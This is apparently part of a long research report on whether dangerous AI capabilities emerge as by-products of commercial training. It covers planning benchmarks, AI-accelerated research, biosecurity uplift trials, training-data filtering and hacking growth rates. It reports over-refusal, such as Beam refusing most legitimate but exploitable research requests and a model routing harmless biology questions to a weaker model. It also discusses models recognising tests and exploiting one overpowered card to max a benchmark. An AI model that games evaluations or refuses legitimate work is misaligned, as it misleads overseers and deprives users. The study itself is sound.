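Complex games can help test whether models' planning ability extends beyond the tasks developers train for, because these games require planning but there is little commercial demand for language models that play them. Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, around *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The benchmark uses a part of the game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at.

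In the July 2026 experiments, models received the rulebook, played the game up to 30 times and could take notes between games. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three scored far below an expert who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

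The models made tactical and strategic mistakes. In this game, *fatigue* removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few kinds of deck, though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, but a more detailed guide later helped more.

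Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started from a higher level. This gives some support to the deep world, in which general progress improves everything, but the lack of learning fits the contingent world better. Epoch thought that focused training could probably raise the scores, and that AI companies had not made it a priority.

By late September, Epoch AI had reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do, but the best human player in Epoch's trials had found the same strategy.

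Epoch banned the card on 22 September to measure general skill at the game rather than the discovery of a single trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit had suggested that the original set-up understated the models' ability to learn. Epoch partly agreed but kept the basic arrangement of notes and automatic summaries, so the later gains must come largely from better models.

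Nobody has shown why the models improved. One plausible explanation is that customers want agents to work on jobs too long for the context window. Such an agent has to write down what it has learned and use the notes later. Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes and learned more. If developers trained for this in office and programming tasks, the ability to learn a board game would be a by-product. Developers might also have trained models on similar games, which outsiders could not easily detect.

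Models also improved quickly at the video game *Slay the Spire*. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, a benchmark on which leading models now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Only six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

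*Slay the Spire* is much better known than *Earthborne Rangers*, and players have written a great deal about how to win it, so a high score is weaker evidence of transfer. But that advice was online long before the models could use it well, so it does not by itself explain such a sudden improvement. Epoch has also seen progress on puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and thinks developers are unlikely to have trained on that game.

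The results suggest that planning transfers, but unevenly and sometimes late. If capabilities were strictly contingent, these skills would not have improved unless somebody paid for them, but it is hard to explain on a strictly deep view why models got better at so much else before they could learn from 30 games. This uneven transfer makes dangerous skills harder to forecast, because a single release can bring sudden improvement on an untrained task after a year of slow progress.

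Learning from practice also weakens safety testing. A developer might correctly find in pre-release tests that a model cannot do something dangerous, but a user might then let it practise until it can. Epoch raised this concern in July, when its own results gave little sign that models could learn this way.

### Developers as their own customers

AI developers also use agents for AI research. This work calls for long-horizon planning, but the main buyer is the company that trained the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on long, difficult tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic.

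Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure one part of this skill, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model decided what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

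They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same limits as the models, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that takes the best expert 40. The uncertainty is large (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), mostly because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone made little difference. An average attempt by the model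 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months. Models have mainly become faster at reaching results that a good researcher could achieve.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. An AI reviewer found no wholly new idea in 540 of the models' submissions. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, so this is better evidence about the tasks than about any gap between AI and people. The tasks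 did not test the ability to choose which problem to study, which may be the most valuable part of a researcher's judgement.

It is unclear whether developers deliberately trained models for this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may have improved "as a byproduct of general capability gains", because leading companies may not yet train for it directly. But one of their own results complicates that explanation: the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. If general capability were the only cause, this relationship should have stayed about the same. Developers may have begun to train for research skill around that time, or general capability may have reached a level at which it became much more useful for research.

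Weak consumer demand would do little to hold back models that can design training runs. A consumer who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from this ability, but with a multiplier of 2, the developer can get the same result from a series of experiments in half the time on the same hardware. It can use that faster research to improve every product it sells. It can also use the model privately for months before release, or never release it, so it would still have a reason to build the model if customers refused to buy it.

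There are signs that the advantage already exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do the same.

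Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The redactions show that Anthropic considers knowledge about speeding up AI research valuable to its competitors. A developer that chose not to use such a capability might still face rivals that did.

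Other evidence suggests that AI cannot yet replace researchers. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. But a developer can profit without full automation, because an agent that runs experiments overnight under a researcher's direction already saves time, and each improvement to the agent saves more.

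Customers do have an indirect influence, because they and the investors who expect their future payments fund the computing power. If sales of coding agents collapsed, a company would have less to spend on all its research. A consumer preference for assistants with no skill at AI research would change very little, since the company could train one model for consumers and keep another for itself.

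## Weapons-relevant biology and the market for science

A coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, but a model that advises a biologist usually can't carry out the experiment. It has to rely on what it has read and what the biologist reports. This difference may explain why models have improved less evenly in biology than in hacking. It also makes biology a good case for asking whether developers can separate a dangerous skill from related useful ones.

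### What medicine and weapons have in common

Vaccine developers need to know how viruses infect cells and why an experiment on a virus failed. Gene therapy companies redesign harmless viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need some of the same knowledge. Anthropic says the capabilities that malicious users might exploit also make AI promising for scientists.

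One of Anthropic's risk tests measures a skill that employers would also hire for. To assess Mythos Preview, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, on a task in which the model designs short genetic sequences. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and it graded the models by the same rubric as the human candidates. Anthropic treats a high score as an early sign of an ability that could also help someone design something harmful.

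Commercial demand for biology overlaps only partly with weapons-relevant biology, since no medical customer wants to know how to spread a disease. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a set of 398 requests that it thinks a general-purpose model should refuse. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 149 of these, more than a third, concern legitimate research that somebody could exploit, so they could come from scientists in the course of their work.

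Biological skill also has several parts. Textbook knowledge is what anyone can look up. Laboratory troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Planning means choosing a workable route from start to finish and anticipating what will go wrong. The last part is hands-on work, which the user must do and a model can only advise on.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

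Scores on the WMDP questions rise with general capability. The questions mostly test textbook knowledge and are easier than they look. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material, and many questions include an image. In the version that evaluators now use, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten.

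Experts averaged about 22 per cent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except AI models and colleagues. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model of the time outperformed 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions within their own specialities. The table combines their results with scores Anthropic has published for its 2026 models.

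| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet access only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |

Scores have hardly moved since Mythos Preview in April 2026. Differences of a few points mean little, because an older version of Anthropic's testing software put Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5, 59 per cent to 56. If experts disagree about some of the answers, the models may be close to the highest possible score.

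Models that anyone can download do almost as well. Reflection AI tested 13 of them, including its own Beam, on the 107 questions that need no image. On these questions, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 per cent and Beam scored 52, while experts averaged 21.1. Beam came first with 61 per cent on a related test about human pathogens of biosecurity concern. In hacking, by contrast, downloadable models were still months behind the best commercial ones in July.

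### Whether models help people in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use this knowledge in tasks that involved no lab work. Ten people without science backgrounds answered biology questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds worked on longer computing tasks, each with either AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

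Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. With models, novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About nine in ten novices gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so some participants must have rejected or spoiled good answers. In one long virology exercise, the models gave participants no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the task models help with most, finding the right source.

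Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

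Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped a little with individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

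The trial can't rule out that models help in a laboratory, because so few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help. The results make a very large effect from the 2025 models unlikely, but today's models are much stronger, and no trial of this size has tested them.

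Test scores and practical help differ partly because experts write the test questions. A novice may not know the technical terms or what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the task that required choosing the right materials, models often gave wrong answers, and people who used them asked for correct materials no more often than people who didn't. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handwork is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

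Anthropic found something similar among the more experienced users who tested Mythos 5.1. Those who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while the others carried those errors into their plans.

Reflection AI tested planning, which falls between the written tests and laboratory work, by giving 20 people without scientific training five hours and one AI model each to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used the rival model Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The many zeros support this for most users, but the study had no comparison group working without a model. A developer deciding whether to release a model should probably also worry more about the one person who scored 56 than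 about the median participant.

### Did Mythos Preview improve less in biology?

Mythos Preview is a useful test of whether dangerous skills improve together. Anthropic described its progress in hacking as a "striking leap", but judged its biology profile "effectively similar" to earlier models' for risk assessment. If both skills depended on a single ability, one would expect both to have improved sharply.

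The contrast is weaker than those two phrases suggest, because biology scores also rose.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| First long virology task (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task (maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Critical failures in biologists' written plans (out of 18) | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The last row comes from a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons experience, tried to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus with a model's help. Graders checked 18 points, and a mistake at any one would have made the whole procedure fail. No one succeeded in writing a complete plan. Part of the improvement may be chance, because the groups were small and users of the older Opus 4.5 had averaged only 5.6 failures in a trial with slightly different conditions.

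Anthropic's verdict was also about broad risk categories. The company already treated its models as possibly able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The next category covers much more advanced help with new weapons, and a model can improve a good deal without reaching it.

Modest gains at each step can multiply the number of working exploits, and a laboratory plan is also a chain of steps. With 6.6 critical failures in 18 points, the average success rate per point is 63 per cent. If the points were independent, about 0.03 per cent of plans would have no critical failures. With 4.3 failures, the rate per point is 76 per cent, and about 0.7 per cent of plans would have none. Nobody would notice that 27-fold increase in a trial with a dozen participants. Real mistakes are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative. But the same underlying improvement could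 produce a large visible jump in hacking, where the model is now good enough for small gains per step to add many complete successes, and almost no visible change in biology, where it is not.

Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 gives better evidence than Mythos Preview alone, which is inconclusive. Opus 5, whose training left out cyber tasks, was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but the two were level on the VCT. A single ability could explain both results only if VCT scores had almost stopped rising with ability, which is possible because the scores are flat. Anthropic restricted more biology in Mythos 5 than in Opus 5, so it evidently saw some difference between them.

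The experts who tested Mythos Preview gave a reason to expect the skills to develop separately. They found it excellent at summarising research across several fields, and the median expert thought it saved meaningful time. But it chose complicated approaches over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. One expert said it had proposed technical solutions that would guarantee failure. A hacking agent also makes bad proposals, but it can test and discard them in seconds.

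Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts on Dyno's sequence design task, a biology task that a computer can score. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, matched the top human candidates, although Anthropic still found that it had poor strategic judgement and rarely produced new ideas. The important division may therefore be between work that a computer can check and work that needs a laboratory, rather than between hacking and biology.

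Anthropic's models improved at virology while the company concentrated on code. I would expect a less even pattern than this if the abilities were fully separate, and a more even one if they all came from a single general ability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If weapons-relevant biology depends on particular facts, a developer can try to keep those facts out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

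The filter worked in two stages. An AI model first drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple search then looked for these terms in every training document and cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents without further review. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, identified which of the rest were really about dangerous subjects. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

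The strictest version removed every document the search had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, and did not use the classifier. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training and removed about 5 per cent of that phase's documents instead of 9.

The filtered models knew far less about hazardous biology. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on general tests, including school and college biology, hardly changed. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of those tests because these subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The results show that most customers would lose little, but not how much a virologist would lose.

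Filtering also withstood retraining, which matters most for models that people can download and alter. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted substantially. They also tested *circuit breaking*, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

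An attacker with enough data could presumably go further. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the harder part would be collecting good data. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary. A model with a search tool could find such material itself. Adding circuit breaking prevented this failure, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both retrained and given the information.

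These were small models by commercial standards, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one got half the WMDP biology questions right. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers, including Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

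Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking, because the hazardous biological facts come from a small share of documents, whereas much of a model's skill at attacking software comes from learning to program. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering does little about propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not depend on precise facts.

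### Knowledge that a developer can take out

A filter must keep or remove each document, and it can err by keeping hazardous material or removing useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates this with models trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which left related material in other subjects. A strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and environment, subjects that many scientific customers would pay for.

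The alternative in that study, *selective gradient masking*, keeps the biology articles but directs what the model learns from them into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can later disable. It removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than either filter. It was also less affected by labelling errors, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the designated parameters. GRAM, the modular training method, works similarly.

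Both methods could reduce the conflict between safety and sales by letting a company give a hospital access to biology knowledge that it withholds from anonymous users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could do the same if a company keeps control of its model and connects trusted users to a database of the missing knowledge. The method's main weakness would then become a way to sell that knowledge separately. None of this would work for a downloadable model, because anyone with a copy can supply the information too.

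### Who pays for removal

If a developer removed hazardous biology from its models, the loss would fall on virologists, vaccine developers and some gene therapy companies, while programmers, who pay for much of the training, would lose almost nothing. None of these studies measured the lost sales, but one of Anthropic's exercises suggests that the loss could be large for the people affected. Teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task considered it impossible without the model.

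Anthropic currently restricts access to the knowledge instead of removing it, but this also has a drawback. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 switched users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. A student with a harmless question therefore got a worse answer than they had paid for. Anthropic can exempt approved users from its filters, which helps established laboratories more than students or small companies.

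Training a model to refuse is cheaper still, but it poorly separates dangerous requests from legitimate research. Beam answered 97.2 per cent of SecureBio's harmless biology questions, so ordinary users lose little. But it refused 67.3 per cent of requests about legitimate but exploitable research, slightly more than the 62.9 per cent it refused of those related to catastrophic harm. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the refusals away.

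The revenue lost through removal, *pc* in the earlier illustration, is small for a company that mostly sells coding tools and larger for one that sells to drug companies. Filtering should therefore be attractive to a developer like Reflection AI, which built Beam for coding, reasoning and agents and cannot withdraw it once people have copies. Its pretraining filters removed personal data and sexual content, but it has deferred filters for particular dangers to future models. It justified the release partly by finding that Beam added no material risk compared with other downloadable models. Each developer that uses this standard gives the next one a more capable model to compare its own with.

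## How the cases compare

Weapons-relevant biology differs from the other five cases because a developer can keep much of it out of a model while most customers lose little. The other skills are harder to separate from what customers want, or nobody has published a good attempt. A capability has two rows in the table where its parts have different buyers or different evidence. The table omits flattery and deception because they are propensities rather than capabilities.

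| Capability | Who pays for it | Sold skill it comes with | Strongest evidence that it is a by-product | Strongest evidence against | How cheaply a developer can separate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Programmers and security teams | Debugging | Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 without training on cyber tasks | That training may still have included repairing memory errors | Very expensive, because repair needs the same skill |
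| Writing exploits | Few customers before 2026, many defenders since | Coding and persistence | Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, against 2 for Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 stayed well behind Mythos 5 | Partly, by leaving out cyber tasks |
| Code-breaking | Hardly anyone | Mathematics and reasoning | Two companies found weaknesses separately | Both may have trained on cryptography problems | Unknown |
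| Knowing facts about itself | Users of assistants and agents | Part of the assistant itself | Chat models know more about themselves than their base models do | Customers want it for its own sake | Removal would make the product worse |
| Recognising tests | Nobody | Assistant behaviour and writing code that passes checks | o3 mentioned tests more after training that included no alignment tests | In small open models, much of it is sensitivity to format | Unknown, though realistic tests make it less useful |
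| Persuasion | Advertisers, campaigns and charities | Quick, informative answers | Debaters drew level once researchers made the AI as slow and brief as a person | A reward model made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one | Cheap to leave out the extra training, expensive to remove the rest |
| Planning long jobs | Most buyers of agents | Sold directly | Models improved at an obscure board game | Developers pay for environments in which agents practise | Expensive, though training in restraint is cheaper |
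| Choosing research experiments | Developers themselves | Work as an agent | Developers may not yet train for it | It began to grow faster relative to general capability | Unknown, and developers want to keep it |
| Written knowledge of dangerous biology | Drug companies and laboratories | Help with science | Virology scores rose while Anthropic concentrated on code | Models lost it when researchers filtered a small share of their data | Cheap for most customers, probably not for virologists |
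| Practical help with dangerous laboratory work | Laboratories | Help with experiments | Biologists' plans had fewer critical failures with a newer model | Novices with models did no better on the core tasks | Unknown |

### Overlap matters more than demand

Demand for a capability is a poor guide to how easily a developer can remove it. Removing a model's ability to recognise tests could conflict with what users want an assistant to know about itself, even though nobody pays for that ability. Drug companies pay for virology knowledge, but a developer could filter it out without most of its customers noticing. In the earlier numerical illustration, the firm's decision depended on how many coding points it would lose by removing exploit skill, which depends on how much coding and exploit skill have in common.

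Finding software flaws takes nearly the same skills as repairing them, so it is the clearest by-product in the table. Exploit writing is mostly a by-product too, but targeted training may explain some of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5. Other developers have reached similar skill soon after the leaders. AISI found that downloadable models' lag in cyber skill had shrunk from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. If hacking skill comes with coding skill, rivals should catch up like this, but they could also have trained for hacking.

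Test recognition is probably also a by-product, arising from several kinds of training at once. It is the purest case in one respect, because no buyer's demand for it could explain why models have it.

Planning and self-knowledge are different because customers want them directly. The by-product in these cases is any capability beyond what customers are buying, such as planning skill that carries over to tasks nobody trained the model to do. Skill at choosing experiments is also in direct demand, but from the same company that sells the model.

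Developers' deliberate choices have the most effect on persuasion and text-based knowledge of biology. A developer can make a model more persuasive by training it to persuade, and can reduce its knowledge of biology by removing documents from its training data.

Three rows have too little evidence to classify firmly. For code-breaking, nobody has published tests of a model trained without cryptography. For choosing experiments, it would help to know whether and when developers began training models to do it. Classifying practical laboratory help firmly would require another large trial, this time with current models.

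### When a by-product finds buyers

The table describes late 2026, and some entries would have been different a year earlier. The entry for exploit skill changed fastest, because defenders wanted access as soon as Anthropic announced the capability. Anthropic also helped create the demand. It gave partners usage credits and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

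The same sequence could happen with any capability that someone finds useful. Testing reveals the capability, publicity attracts customers, and those customers give developers a reason to train for it. Developers may soon have such a reason to train for persuasion now that ChatGPT carries advertisements, though OpenAI says advertisers do not influence its answers. Code-breaking has attracted the interest of a government, which may become a customer or a regulator.

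Once developers train for a skill directly, outsiders can learn very little about what caused its later growth by measuring that growth. Suppose each new model gains 10 points on a test of exploit skill. General coding practice may have contributed 6 points and security practice 4, or either one may have contributed all 10, but an outsider sees only the total. More releases do not help if the developer expands both kinds of practice together, because every split fits the scores equally well.

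A result from December shows why it can be hard to identify what caused an advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. This is a large advance, and it partly addresses the objection that such tests include only weak networks. But OpenAI was already offering a cyber model to defenders by then, so the advance could have come from general improvement, security training, or both.

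Experiments partly avoid this difficulty. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show how much cyber skill a model could gain in July 2026 without training on cyber tasks. They make Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable, but they cannot establish what went into a different model months earlier. Establishing that would require the training records or saved copies of the model from each stage.

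Developers' statements from the time are the next best evidence, and their exact wording matters. Carlini and colleagues ruled out only explicit training in hacking, whereas *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security-related tasks. A model with no explicit training in hacking could still have practised many security-related tasks as part of ordinary programming.

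Changes in training methods can also move a capability from one category to another. Epoch AI points out that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else, so each new skill needed its own project. Later, language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. By-products, which had been rare, became common with this newer method.

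### Growth rates across fields

The cases describe each capability separately, so they cannot show whether dangerous skills grow faster than skills in general. Epoch AI's indices for particular fields cannot show this either, because their scaling makes every field rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

The formula behind the index shows how this happens. It gives a model of capability *C* an expected score of *σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and steepness *a*. If hacking ability grows twice as fast as general capability, so that it equals 2*C*, the expected score is *σ*(*a*(2*C* − *D*)), which equals *σ*(2*a*(*C* − *D*/2)). The fitting procedure would estimate the benchmark to be twice as steep and half as difficult, and the faster growth would not appear in the index. A sudden jump by one model would still appear,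 which is why the Cyber-ECI could place Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

Time horizons are more useful here because an hour of human work means roughly the same thing in every field. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the institute's hacking tasks with METR's software tasks, using the longest task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder reports that the research firm Lyptus Research made a separate estimate for hacking and tested ten security professionals for comparison. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine benchmarks from other fields.

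Growth in general capability has to be converted from index points into a doubling time. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year equals about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

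| Measure | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, converted from the ECI | Since September 2024 | About 4.3 months |
| Software tasks (METR) | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Hacking tasks (AISI) | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Hacking tasks (Lyptus Research) | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Mathematics contest questions | Up to mid-2025 | About 3 months |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Up to mid-2025 | About 20 months |

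Up to early 2026, hacking ability therefore improved about as fast as general capability, or slightly more slowly. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, a range that includes the figures for software and general capability. METR's software tasks include some on cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ExploitBench and METR's time horizons among the components of the general index. This overlap makes the rates look more alike than they otherwise would.

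In the deep world, where one ability determines skill in every field, a dangerous skill should rise whenever general capability does, though not necessarily at the same speed. The same gain in ability might double the length of the tasks a model can complete in one field and triple it in another. But if general progress speeds up, progress in every field should speed up too.

Hacking passes this test. After reasoning models appeared, the ECI rose 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Lyptus Research's doubling time for hacking is 9.8 months measured since 2019 and 5.7 months measured since 2024. This could also happen in the contingent world, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived at about the same time and suit any task that a computer can check. Epoch's WeirdML index showed no such acceleration, which fits the contingent world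 better, though its earlier data are sparse.

If a dangerous skill keeps pace with commercial skills even though nobody is paying for it, that is still some evidence against the contingent world. Few customers wanted exploits before 2026, so in that world exploit skill should have fallen behind coding. AISI's tasks test this skill because they require models to exploit weaknesses as well as find them. The most likely alternative explanation is that developers trained models on hacking puzzles because the puzzles are easy to score. I still think the growth rates modestly favour the by-product explanation.

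If a dangerous capability grew faster than general capability, that would suggest targeted training or heavy investment in a closely related skill. Hacking may have started to do this in April 2026. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its trend for hacking, whereas including Mythos Preview in METR's software data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. AISI could not measure the new pace properly because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours.

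Even then, the answer depends on which part of hacking one measures. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 never did. The sharper rise in complete control could reflect special training, or just small gains adding up over a chain of steps.

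A skill that grows more slowly than general capability does not necessarily lack buyers. Many people would pay for a car that drives itself, yet Tesla's system improved far more slowly than language models did at mathematics. Computer use through a screen also lags. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter there than in software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. On one benchmark of computer use, 75 per cent of failures were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks. In the deep world, a bottleneck of this kind is the natural explanation for a skill that lags.

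Virology scores have barely moved since April 2026 while general capability has kept rising. This may reflect slower growth, or the test may be near its ceiling. METR's 2025 comparison did not test laboratory protocols, but METR listed such a test among the experiments it might run next. Persuasion and test recognition also lack a comparable growth rate, and time horizons may never provide one, because the method works only where longer tasks are harder. Someone who is hard to persuade does not necessarily take longer to persuade than someone who is easy to persuade.

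## Does market demand limit risk?

AI systems' hacking skill grew about as fast as their general capability, even though few customers were paying for exploits at the time. This counts against the view that weak demand holds dangerous skills back, but people who trust the market to limit risk make several claims. Some think companies will not build what nobody buys. Others think customers will insist on systems they can control, that specialised services will undercut general agents, or that a skill without funding is bound to lag. Each claim is true of some capabilities but not others.

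### What nobody buys, nobody builds

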